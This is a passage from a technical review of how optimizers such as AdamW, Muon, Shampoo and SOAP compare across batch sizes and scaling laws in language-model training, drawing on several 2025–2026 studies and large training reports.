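*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) reports the most thorough test. It compares Adam, Lion, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP (in the KL-SOAP variant) at batch sizes from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, with each optimizer tuned separately at each batch size. The model is a 12-layer transformer with about 85 million parameters in its hidden matrices, trained on 1.7 billion tokens.

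SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012 nats. At 2 million it fell to third place, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo, which is equivalent to about 13% of compute at a scaling exponent of 0.05. Muon was 0.0035 nats ahead of Shampoo at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 behind at 2 million. Identical runs in other studies differ by about as much, so the change in the best optimizer from SOAP to Shampoo is the stronger result. That change also appeared when Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the size of the weights, although SOAP then led by only 0.0003 nats at 1 million tokens.

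They repeated the comparison with a smaller model trained on 470 million tokens. This time they tuned the optimizers only at 256,000 tokens per batch and used a fixed rule to adjust the settings for larger batches. The table gives the losses in bits per byte.

| Optimizer | 256,000 tokens | 512,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.071 | 1.083 | 1.112 | 1.179 |
| SOAP (KL-SOAP) | 1.072 | 1.081 | 1.104 | 1.161 |
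| Shampoo | 1.075 | 1.085 | 1.104 | 1.153 |
| AdamW | 1.108 | 1.140 | 1.200 | 1.439 |

Shampoo again overtook SOAP at a batch size of 2 million tokens. AdamW fell further behind as batches grew, in line with Essential AI's results, but the effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. The rule came from a sweep with Muon and keeps the learning rate fixed, but AdamW may have needed a higher one for larger batches.

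A batch of 2 million tokens is very large for these runs, leaving only 813 steps in the main experiment. Under the law by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, a batch of about 0.5 million tokens would already require 20% more training tokens in a run of this length. Even with the best adjustment rule that Dang and colleagues found, Muon's loss rose from 3.265 with a batch of 128,000 tokens to 3.380 with 2 million, equivalent to wasting about half the compute. A developer would accept that waste only to save time. If the change from SOAP to Shampoo as the best optimizer moves with the critical batch size, it would occur at a batch of roughly 7 to 14 million tokens in a run of 100 billion tokens, but nobody has tested this.

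Vyas and colleagues found the opposite trend in their original SOAP experiments, which used ordinary SOAP and a different model. SOAP's lead over Shampoo grew as the batch size increased from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. SOAP can also work well with much larger batches. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA report gains over AdamW with SOAP and Muon variants at batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens.

### Rules for adjusting Muon's settings

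Retuning at every batch size takes a lot of compute, so developers would prefer one rule that works for all of them. Theory provides at least two such rules for Muon. One is meant to keep the random motion of the weights the same over a given number of tokens. Muon's steps have a fixed size for a given learning rate, so when a batch $\kappa$ times as large leaves $1/\kappa$ as many steps, the learning rate must grow by a factor of $\kappa$ for the weights to cover the same distance. The momentum coefficient $\mu$ becomes $\mu^\kappa$, so that momentum averages over the same number of tokens.

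The other rule minimizes an upper bound on how far training ends from a stationary point. With weight decay and momentum fixed, the part of the bound that depends on the learning rate has the form

$$\frac{c_1}{K\eta} + c_2\,\eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2K}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{M}{D}}.$$

The first term is large when the steps are too small to make progress, and the second is large when they are too big. For a fixed number of tokens, this gives the square-root rule. It also implies that the best learning rate falls as $D^{-0.5}$ at a fixed batch size, an exponent close to the −0.56 that Filatov and colleagues measured for Scion.

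Dang and colleagues tested both rules among 216 for language modeling. The rules differed in whether they kept the learning rates and Muon's weight decay fixed or scaled them with the batch size or its square root, and in whether they kept the averaging coefficients fixed or adjusted them to cover the same number of tokens. They tuned Muon at 128,000 tokens per batch, then applied every rule at four larger batch sizes. They ran a similar grid of 648 rules for image classification on CIFAR-5M, a dataset of small images.

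For language modeling, the best rule on average kept the learning rates fixed and raised weight decay in proportion to batch size. This holds constant the fraction of the data that still influences the weights, as *Power Lines* recommends. For images, the best rule scaled the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and left weight decay unchanged. The best language rule did no better on images than leaving all settings alone, and the square-root rule did worse than no adjustment on language at batch sizes of 1 million tokens and above. Dang and colleagues suggest that the image runs may have been much closer to convergence.

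For language modeling alone, the best rule's loss was on average only 0.0015 nats above the lowest at each batch size, and never more than about 0.004 above it. Square-root scaling of the learning rates did slightly better at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens per batch, but a fixed learning rate was best from 1 million tokens upward. This fits the earlier finding that the best learning rate stops rising near the critical batch size. Adjusting Muon's momentum to cover the same number of tokens at every batch size raised the loss at 2 million tokens per batch from 3.380 to 3.582. Making the same adjustment to $\beta_2$ for the weights that AdamW still updates, as Marek and colleagues propose, lowered the loss by 0.003 at the same batch size.

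### A noisy quadratic with one direction

Dang and colleagues explain these results with a noisy quadratic model. In one direction, the loss is $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and $w$ is the distance from the minimum. The batch gradient is $hw$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt M$.

Muon becomes very simple here. Orthogonalizing a single number leaves only its sign, so every step has length $\eta$ and only the direction is uncertain. Without momentum, the average step towards the minimum is

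$$\eta\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{h|w|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{M}{2}}\right).$$

The error function, erf, is proportional to its argument when the argument is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. If noise dominates, the average step therefore grows as $\eta\sqrt M$. Over $D/M$ steps, the total movement is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt M$, so keeping it constant requires the square-root rule. If the gradient is much stronger than the noise, the sign is almost always right and the total movement is proportional to $\eta/M$, so the learning rate has to grow linearly with the batch size.

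In simulations with a tuned learning rate and a momentum of 0.9, the exponent of the best learning rate fell between these limits, rising from 0.59 to 0.79 and then 0.90 as $h^2/\sigma^2$ rose from 0.001 to 0.03 and then 1. A real network has millions of directions with different values of $h^2/\sigma^2$, but each group of weights has a single learning rate. For a batch 16 times as large, the square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by 4, which suits the noisy directions but is too small an increase for those with a clear gradient.

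### Two directions and a change of winner

With two directions, the model can also reverse the ranking of two optimizers. Take plain gradient descent and Newton's method, which preconditions the gradient by dividing it by the curvature in each direction. Let $x_i$ be the fraction of the remaining distance that a noiseless step removes in direction $i$. For gradient descent, $x_i = \eta h_i$, so progress is slow in flat directions. For Newton's method, $x_i = \eta$ in every direction. If each $w_i$ starts with variance 1, the expected loss after $K$ steps without momentum is

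$$\frac12\sum_i\left[h_i(1-x_i)^{2K} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{M h_i}\,x_i^2\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-x_i)^{2j}\right].$$

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second is the noise the steps have added. Newton's method removes the initial error in a flat direction faster, but it also divides the noise there by a small $h_i$.

In the example that Dang and colleagues use for their proof, one direction is sharp and has no noise ($h = 1$). The other is flat and noisy, with $h = 1/(D+1)$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/(4D)$. For a large number of training examples $D$, the lowest expected losses satisfy these limits:

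| Batch size | Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $D$ | at most $0.122/D$ | at least $0.125/D$ |
| $D$ | 1 | at least $0.5/D$ | at most $0.125/D$ |

With single-example batches, gradient descent at $\eta = 1$ removes the sharp error in one step and has $D$ steps to move gradually along the flat direction without amplifying the noise there. With one huge batch, it takes only one step, which barely moves it along the flat direction, while Newton's method can remove both errors in that step. Momentum, even when tuned, doesn't prevent this reversal in which optimizer is better.

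The proof shows that such a reversal can occur, but Dang and colleagues chose the two directions to produce it, and the guaranteed lead for gradient descent in the small-batch case is only about 3%. The result is consistent with Marek and colleagues' finding that plain gradient descent catches up when batches are tiny. It doesn't explain why Shampoo overtakes SOAP, since both are preconditioned. Dang and colleagues found somewhat closer evidence in small matrix regression problems, where, with enough noise, the best optimizer changed from Muon at small batches to Shampoo at large ones.

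### Small-batch updates in the sharpest directions

To look for the same effect in a language model, Dang and colleagues started from checkpoints of their tuned Muon run with 128,000 tokens per batch. From each checkpoint they continued training for 134 million tokens, about 8% of the full run. They computed a small-batch update from every batch and a large-batch update from the average of every 16 batches, as in training with 2 million tokens per batch. The large-batch updates used a learning rate four times as high, following the square-root rule. They could then apply small-batch updates in some directions and large-batch updates in all the others.

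Switching every direction from small-batch to large-batch updates raised the loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of that increase in branches that started between steps 1,000 and 9,000. Keeping them in 768 random directions instead changed the increase by at most 3%. Keeping them in only the 16 sharpest directions removed up to 27% of the increase, but had no effect at one checkpoint.

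So a tiny part of the network accounts for much of the immediate loss penalty from a larger batch under the square-root rule. The test doesn't show why. The large-batch updates may have moved too little in sharp directions, as the theory suggests, or the fourfold learning rate may have made them overshoot. The effect disappeared in branches that started at steps 11,000 and 12,000, when the learning rate was already low, and the test did not measure the loss at the end of a full run. It also used only Muon, so it isn't direct evidence of why the ranking of optimizers changes with batch size.

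### Batch size and the conflicting rankings

Wen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Semenov and colleagues over MARS and Muon mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. This explanation is plausible because Marek and colleagues found that gaps between optimizers shrink at small batches, and imperfect tuning can more easily reverse a small gap.

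But small batches don't seem to favor MARS. In Semenov and colleagues' tests with 124 million parameters, MARS caught up with AdamW as the batch grew from 16,000 to 262,000 tokens. SOAP still had the lowest loss in Dang and colleagues' comparison at a batch size of 128,000 tokens, just above the range in question, although that comparison included neither MARS nor AdEMAMix. Batch size may therefore explain part of the disagreement at small scale, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreement at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues' batches were as large as Wen and colleagues'.

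Qiu and colleagues found a saving of 1.4 times for Muon, while Wen and colleagues found 1.1 to 1.2 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Differences in batch size probably don't explain this gap. Shah and colleagues found in some of their tests that Muon's advantage over AdamW grows with batch size. If that holds here, Wen and colleagues should have found the larger saving, because they used about a million tokens per batch and Qiu and colleagues used only 131,000.

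## Whether an optimizer changes the slope of the scaling law or its level

On a log-log plot of loss against compute, a better optimizer can lower the whole line by the same amount or make it steeper. A lower line with the same slope saves the same factor in compute at every scale. With a steeper line, the saving grows with the compute budget, so small experiments would understate the saving at larger budgets.

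### How much a small difference in slope matters

Suppose AdamW's loss falls as $C^{-\gamma}$ and another optimizer's as $C^{-\gamma'}$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for AdamW's compute gives the compute multiplier

$$s(C) = s(C_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma'/\gamma\,-\,1}.$$

The table assumes an exponent of 0.050 for AdamW and a saving of 1.4 times at $10^{21}$ operations.

| Exponent of the other optimizer | Saving at $10^{21}$ operations | Saving at $10^{25}$ operations |
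|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.050 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.051 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.052 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A difference of 0.001 in the exponent changes the saving by about 20% over a factor of 10,000 in compute. The decline in Muon's saving that Wen and colleagues found at the Chinchilla ratio, from 1.41 to 1.18 times, would follow if Muon's exponent were 0.002 below AdamW's. A study therefore has to measure the exponents accurately to the third decimal place to determine whether an optimizer changes the slope.

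### Separate fits for each optimizer

The obvious approach is to fit the Chinchilla law to each optimizer's runs and compare the exponents. Volkova and colleagues tried this with over 250 runs of AdamW, Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. Their models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and came from two families, one modelled on OLMo 2 and the other on Llama, each trained on its own web dataset. The runs used 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, in batches of half a million tokens. They tuned every setting on the smallest model, then retuned only the learning rate at each larger size.

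AdamW had the steepest fitted exponents ($\alpha = 0.49$, $\beta = 0.38$) and Scion the shallowest ($\alpha = 0.34$, $\beta = 0.24$). These exponents are weak evidence that AdamW improves fastest with scale, because the same fits put the irreducible loss $E$, which can't depend on the optimizer, at 2.11 nats for AdamW and 1.80 for Scion.

The fits go wrong because $A$ and $\alpha$ trade off against each other, as described earlier. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.40 to 0.49 and multiplying $A$ by 5.8 leaves the penalty $A/N^\alpha$ unchanged for a model with 280 million parameters. At the two ends of the range of model sizes, the penalty changes by only about 15%, and small shifts in the other constants can offset that. All five sets of constants predict a loss of about 2.6 for a 280-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. When Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time, Shampoo's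 $B$ was 96 with a standard deviation of 973.

The forecast by Wen and colleagues that AdamW would catch up with Muon at 7 billion parameters rests on separate fits of this kind.

### One law with shared exponents

Volkova and colleagues therefore propose a law in which all optimizers share the same five constants, and each has two factors of its own:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^\alpha} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^\beta}.$$

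The shared constants come from a fit to the AdamW runs, so AdamW has $\rho_N = \rho_D = 1$. For each other optimizer, only $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$ are then fit. If the data-efficiency factor $\rho_D$ is 2, the model performs as if it had been trained with AdamW on twice as many tokens. If $\rho_N$ is 2, it performs as if it had been trained with AdamW and had twice as many parameters.

| Optimizer | $\rho_N$, OLMo family | $\rho_D$, OLMo family | $\rho_N$, Llama family | $\rho_D$, Llama family |
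|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 0.95 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.99 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

In both families $\rho_N$ stays close to 1, so nearly all the benefit comes from the data term. The size of that benefit varies more, with Muon's $\rho_D$ at 2.08 in one family and 1.41 in the other, a gap far larger than the stated errors. The families differ in dataset, activation function, placement of normalization layers and normalization inside attention, so the experiment can't show which of these affects the benefit.

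Tuning may also have contributed. The longest run had about 200 times as many tokens as the shortest, yet weight decay and all other settings except the learning rate came from the 50-million-parameter model. Muon's 1.41 is close to the highest token savings that Wen and colleagues found with more thorough tuning, but 2.08 is well above them.

The shared law assumes that the exponents are the same for every optimizer, so a good fit could support that assumption but the fitted factors can't. The evidence from the fit is mixed. When Volkova and colleagues fitted only models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses of the largest ones, the shared law had less than half the mean squared error of the separate fits. That favors shared exponents, although in the OLMo family the test extrapolates only from 0.77 to 1.5 billion parameters. On the runs used for fitting, the shared law does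 worse. Its error for Muon is $3.1\times10^{-4}$ in the OLMo family and $0.7\times10^{-4}$ in the Llama family, compared with about $0.1\times10^{-4}$ for a separate fit. If these are also mean squared errors, the shared law typically misses Muon's losses in the OLMo family by 0.018 nats, several times the difference between identical runs. Volkova and colleagues restrict $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$ to the range of models and data they fitted.

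### Training time in place of tokens

Volkova and colleagues also fitted a version of the law for the OLMo family that replaces $D$ with each run's time on eight H100 GPUs. The corresponding factor $\rho_C$ measures how much more efficiently an optimizer uses each second.

| Optimizer | $\rho_N$ | $\rho_C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| SOAP | 0.92 | 1.44 |

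The apparent shift of Muon's advantage from data to parameters is more likely an effect of the formula than a property of Muon. Training time grows with both $N$ and $D$, so the two terms no longer describe separate causes of loss. The formula also implies that a larger model always does better in the same amount of time. This can hold within these runs, which all had at least 30 tokens per parameter, but it can't hold in general, because a model that is too large is trained on too little text in that time. Developers therefore can't use the time-based factors to choose a model size. The factors also depend on the hardware and on how well the programmers optimized each method.

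### Fewer tokens per parameter

The token-based law does give a best model size. Let $N' = \rho_N N$ and $D' = \rho_D D$ be the effective numbers of parameters and tokens. In terms of $N'$ and $D'$, the law is exactly AdamW's, and the effective compute is

$$6N'D' = \rho_N\,\rho_D\,C.$$

An optimizer with its own best allocation therefore reaches the loss that AdamW would reach with $\rho_N\rho_D$ times the compute. If $\rho_N = 1$, the compute multiplier is $\rho_D$ at every scale. For Muon, $\rho_N\rho_D$ is 2.0 and 1.4 in the two families.

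Applying the earlier solution for $N^*$ to the effective quantities, with $\rho_N = 1$, gives

$$N^* \propto \rho_D^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto \rho_D^{-\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad \frac{D^*}{N^*} \propto \rho_D^{-2\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the last power is −1.03, so $\rho_D = 2$ halves the best number of tokens per parameter. In the earlier example with $6\times10^{21}$ operations, AdamW's best model had 7 billion parameters and 144 billion tokens. With $\rho_D = 2$, the best model has 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 2.131 nats instead of 2.172.

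By the earlier estimate, a developer who switches to Muon and stays at 20 tokens per parameter wastes only about 4% of compute if the best ratio is 10.

Qiu and colleagues observed this shift, measuring best ratios of 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon. With $\rho_D = 1.4$, in line with the savings they found, the formula predicts 6.8 for Muon, which is reasonably close. The direction of the shift is more informative than its size. If Muon instead made parameters more efficient ($\rho_N > 1$ with $\rho_D = 1$), its best ratio would be higher than AdamW's, so the lower ratio independently supports a gain in data efficiency.

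### Fits to compute alone

Other studies fit the loss directly to compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW and Muon with MuonMD. Like Hyperball, MuonMD holds the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix constant while Muon changes its direction. It then multiplies every row and column by a learned factor, so the network can strengthen some features and weaken others. The model stores only the combined matrix, so these factors add no computation to the forward and backward passes.

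One study compared AdamW, Muon and MuonMD on mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters, trained on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens of multilingual text. It fitted a power law with no irreducible-loss term to each optimizer's best runs, and all three exponents were near 0.05. At a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD. The intervals for these ratios, 1.49 to 1.63 and 1.94 to 2.11, come from resampling the same runs, so they don't account for tuning errors.

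The baselines had a disadvantage that could affect the slopes. Hägele and colleagues tuned each optimizer's matrix learning rate on the smallest model. For larger models, they lowered Muon's learning rate in proportion to width, which is the right rule for AdamW but not for Muon. They acknowledge that they didn't check how their rules should change for Muon. In the widest model, Muon's learning rate was therefore half what μP would give, while MuonMD's needed no reduction for width. On the AdamW curve that Bjorck and colleagues measured, a twofold error in the learning rate wastes about 5% of compute. This experiment spans a roughly 35-fold range of compute, so wasting 5% at the largest size would lower a fitted exponent by almost 0.001.

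*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* makes a stronger claim for its own optimizer, ADANA. ADANA's running averages cover roughly the last eighth of the steps so far instead of a fixed number of steps, and its weight decay falls in inverse proportion to the step number. The experiments covered models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter. AdamW needed up to about 1.4 times ADANA's compute, and this advantage grew with model size, while the advantages of Muon and AdEMAMix shrank. Decaying AdamW's weight decay as well saved around 10% of compute, and ADANA still saved more than 30% against that stronger baseline.

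Yet the paper's fitted exponents are nearly the same for all the optimizers. The table gives fits for a power law with one floor shared by all optimizers, and for a more flexible law that adds a second power term, $L = a + bC^{-c} + eC^{-f}$.

| Optimizer | Exponent, one power | Steep exponent $c$ | Gradual exponent $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.074 | 0.211 | 0.030 |
| ADANA | 0.075 | 0.217 | 0.030 |
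| Muon | 0.073 | 0.217 | 0.029 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.074 | 0.218 | 0.029 |

The paper concludes that the optimizers differ by a vertical shift and that settling the question needs larger experiments.

An optimizer's compute saving can grow with scale even when the exponents are nearly equal, because the same percentage reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute as the loss curve flattens. The fitted constants for ADANA give a saving of about 1.3 times at $3.6\times10^{18}$ operations and about 1.5 times at 200 times that compute. The second figure assumes that the two gradual exponents are exactly equal, which the printed values have too few decimal places to confirm.

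A fit that omits the irreducible loss could also give the better optimizer a lower exponent, even if its compute saving is the same at every scale. If AdamW always needs exactly 1.4 times as much compute as another optimizer to reach the same loss, then under the corrected Chinchilla law the other optimizer has a local slope of 0.047 at the compute budget where AdamW's is 0.049, because it is further along the same flattening curve.

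The assumed floor changes the fitted exponent much more than the choice of optimizer does. For the same AdamW runs, the exponent rises from 0.048 to 0.074 as the floor rises from nearly zero to 1.05 nats. Exponents are therefore best compared within a single study. According to the same paper, the results of Qiu and colleagues imply exponents between 0.049 and 0.051 for all their optimizers, again with a vertical shift between them. Even within that range, the table at the start of this section shows that the saving could grow or shrink considerably over a factor of 10,000.

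The paper's finding that Muon's advantage shrinks is less well supported than its result for ADANA. The experiments used batches of only 65,536 tokens, and Muon's advantage over AdamW tends to be larger with large batches. Learning rates for the two largest models came from a fitted rule instead of a sweep.

### How acceleration changes the slope on a quadratic

Simple theoretical models show how an optimizer could change the exponent. In one such model, the loss is quadratic, with curvature in direction $i$ proportional to $i^{-q}$, and that direction contributes an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+sq)}$ to the initial loss. When $s$ is small, much of the initial loss lies in flat directions, so the task is hard.

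Gradient descent learns sharp directions first. After $k$ steps it has learned roughly those with curvature above $1/k$, which are the first $k^{1/q}$ directions. The remaining loss is

$$\sum_{i>k^{1/q}} i^{-(1+sq)} \;\propto\; \left(k^{1/q}\right)^{-sq} = k^{-s}.$$

A model that can represent only the first $d$ directions has an additional loss proportional to $d^{-sq}$, however long it trains. The total loss then has the form of the Chinchilla law, with one term for model size and one for training length. Volkova and colleagues prove this under somewhat more general conditions.

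Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum whose memory grows during training, raises the exponent of the training term from $s$ to $s+1$. At $s=1$, doubling the number of steps cuts this term to a quarter instead of a half.

This conflicts with the shared law, in which optimizers change only a multiplier. To reconcile the two, Volkova and colleagues assume that another power law converts the theoretical loss into the measured one, and they choose its exponent to cancel the difference. The conversion must therefore differ between optimizers, even though they all minimize the same loss. The argument shows how to write the theory in the form of the shared law, but it gives no reason to expect equal exponents.

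The quadratic analysis also omits gradient noise. With noisy gradients, plain Nesterov acceleration accumulates noise and can diverge. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports instability in a transformer when AdamW used this kind of momentum without damping. Earlier work found that a damped version remains stable and still improves the exponent in a toy regression problem, which motivated ADANA. The transformer fits show no comparable change in the exponent.

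### Random features and unfinished training

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured the exponent for model size in random-feature regression. In this model, the first layer stays fixed at its random initial weights and only the output weights are trained, so optimizers differ only in how they precondition a linear problem. They trained models with 25 to 5,000 features for 2,000 steps and fitted the exponents to models with at least 200 features. The table shows the results when the variance of the data falls as $i^{-2}$, which they consider typical of language.

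| Method | Exponent for model size | Reduction in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 8% |
| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 11% |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 19% |
| Natural gradient | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 20% |

The natural gradient rescales every direction by the inverse of its curvature. The gap between gradient descent and the natural gradient was 0.055 for data with the flattest variance and about 0.2 for steep data. If this explanation is right, Muon should lose its advantage on text processed to have a flatter spectrum. Ramani and Jain propose testing this with language models but haven't run the experiment.

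The large difference in slope that Ramani and Jain measured comes from unfinished training. For the natural gradient, they computed the exact solution instead of taking steps. They gave gradient descent 2,000 steps at every size, and with 5,000 features its loss was still 86% above that of the exact solution. If gradient descent had nearly finished at 200 features, a gap growing to 86% over a 25-fold increase in size would lower its exponent by $\ln 1.86/\ln 25 = 0.19$, about the whole measured difference. Ramani and Jain attribute only part of the advantage to the limited number of steps and argue that such limits are realistic.

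Real training runs have a limited number of steps, but compute-optimal training gives larger models more tokens, so fixing the number of steps exaggerates how much worse gradient descent gets with model size. The fixed warmup in the 2020 scaling study distorted its exponents in a similar way. Ramani and Jain also note that if the difference in slope lasted, Muon's saving would grow with model size, whereas Wen and colleagues saw it shrink. Ramani and Jain suspect that learned features in real networks gradually replace what preconditioning provides.

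### When the sign of a noisy gradient helps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, add noise to the quadratic problem and tune the learning rate schedule for each amount of data. SignSGD uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same distance. When noise dominates, the average of that sign is proportional to the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They assume the noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature $h$. SignSGD then in effect divides the gradient by $\sqrt h$, so training proceeds as if the curvature were $\sqrt h$ instead of $h$.

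This compresses the range of curvatures, and SignSGD learns flat directions sooner. Its remaining signal error falls with the square of the factor for gradient descent, as $t^{-2s}$ instead of $t^{-s}$, where $t$ is a measure of training time that includes the learning rate. However, SignSGD also forgets past noise more slowly. After tuning, the loss above the irreducible level falls with the amount of data as

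$$D^{-\min\left(s,\;\frac{sq}{sq+1}\right)} \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad D^{-\min\left(2s,\;\frac{sq}{sq+1}\right)} \text{ for SignSGD}.$$

The common term $sq/(sq+1)$ is a statistical limit set by the data, which no method can beat in this problem. On easy tasks, both optimizers reach this limit, and SignSGD's only benefit is that it can use larger batches. On hard tasks only SignSGD can reach it or come closer to it. With $q=2$, two values of $s$ give these results:

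| Task | Data exponent, gradient descent | Data exponent, SignSGD | Critical batch size, gradient descent | Critical batch size, SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, $s=0.75$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | grows as $D^{0.2}$ | grows as $D^{0.6}$ |
| Harder, $s=0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | constant | grows as $D^{0.33}$ |

Because AdamW's update also resembles a sign update, the analysis may explain why AdamW beats gradient descent better than it explains why Muon beats AdamW. The analysis also assumes that each direction of curvature corresponds to a single weight. Where sharp and flat directions mix many weights, AdamW could lose some of this benefit while Muon keeps it. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 analysis by Paquette and colleagues that found Muon can produce the same square-root effect in regression with a matrix of weights.

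### Seven optimizers with the same data exponent

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite result in a different model in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*. They trained a single softmax layer, like the output layer of a language model, to reproduce the labels of a fixed teacher network. They used seven optimizers, including gradient descent, Adam and Muon, and every batch contained new examples.

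They split the loss into two parts. The radial part arises because the weights are too small to make confident predictions, and it shrinks as the weights grow. The tangential part arises because the weights don't point in the same direction as the teacher's. During a run with fixed settings, the parts fell with the number of steps as $t^{-\alpha_r}$ and $t^{-\alpha_t}$:

| Optimizer | Radial exponent $\alpha_r$ | Tangential exponent $\alpha_t$ | $2\alpha_r+\alpha_t$ |
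|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

Adam makes the predictions confident faster but corrects the direction much more slowly. For all seven optimizers, the sum in the last column was within a few percent of 1.

This relation fixes the exponent for tuned training. A higher learning rate lowers the radial loss but raises the tangential loss. Their scaling formulas imply, at a fixed batch size,

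$$L_r \propto \eta^{-m}D^{-\alpha_r}, \qquad L_t \propto \eta^{2m}D^{-\alpha_t},$$

for some positive $m$. The best learning rate keeps the two parts in a fixed proportion, which requires $\eta^{3m} \propto D^{\alpha_t-\alpha_r}$. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$L^* \propto D^{-\alpha_r-(\alpha_t-\alpha_r)/3} = D^{-(2\alpha_r+\alpha_t)/3} = D^{-1/3}.$$

In the experiments, the tuned loss fell with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{-0.341}$ for both gradient descent and Adam. The best learning rate hardly changed with $D$ for gradient descent but fell as $D^{-0.25}$ for Adam, somewhat more slowly than the $D^{-0.32}$ that Bjorck and colleagues measured in language models. For Muon, the best learning rate rose with batch size $M$ as $M^{0.57}$, close to the square-root rule.

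Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer changes the level of the tuned loss but not its slope. Adam and gradient descent have clearly different slopes during a single run, and the difference disappears only when the learning rate is tuned for each amount of data, so comparing optimizers at fixed settings can mislead.

### The assumptions behind the different answers

The four analyses measure different exponents and make different assumptions about the data, the noise and the tuning.

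| Analysis | Power-law curvature in the data | Noise | What varies | Effect of the optimizer on the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkova and colleagues | yes | none | training steps | $s$ rises to $s+1$ with acceleration |
| Ramani and Jain | yes | none | model size at 2,000 steps | 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.31 for natural gradient |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | constant | data, with tuned schedules | larger exponent for SignSGD on hard tasks only |
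| Lee and colleagues | no | from random batches | data, with tuned learning rate and batch size | none |

Noise and tuning explain much of the disagreement. Without noise, an optimizer that learns flat directions faster always has an advantage. With noise and good tuning, the $D$ training examples limit how much any optimizer can learn, and a better optimizer has a steeper slope only if the weaker one falls short of that limit. The data in Lee and colleagues' model have no flat directions, so the model leaves out the main reason to expect a difference.

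Whether Muon can change the slope for language models depends on whether a well-tuned AdamW already learns as much from each token as the data allow, up to a constant factor. If it does, Muon can change only the level. If AdamW falls short because it neglects flat directions that mix many weights, Muon could have a steeper slope. None of the models above trains the hidden layers in which Muon replaces AdamW, so they can't be used to tell which case holds. Fits to language models favor a change in level over the range tested, but they can't rule out a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 in the exponent.

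## What very large training runs have shown

Most controlled comparisons have used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Developers have since used Muon to train models with more than a trillion. Their reports show that Muon works at that size, but they don't measure how much compute it saves.

### Models trained with Muon

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with Muon, which its researchers had estimated needs half the compute of AdamW. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active for each token, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that high-quality text is running short, so the developers wanted an optimizer that helps the model learn more from each token. They held the learning rate at 0.0002 for 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it to 0.00002, with a weight decay of 0.1 and 67 million tokens per batch.

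That batch is large even for such a long run. The law by Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, extrapolated far beyond their experiments, implies that AdamW would need 20% more tokens than the minimum at a batch size of 36 million, and about 37% more at 67 million. An optimizer that tolerates large batches is therefore valuable to a developer with thousands of chips.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI gives this as one of its reasons. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), Muon sped up convergence and tolerated larger batches. The developers trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens and raised the batch size from 16 to 64 million tokens over the first 500 billion. They chose cosine decay because models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule had scored worse on general knowledge tests in early experiments. Semenov and colleagues had found that Muon usually reached a lower loss with warmup-stable-decay,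 but they used far smaller models.

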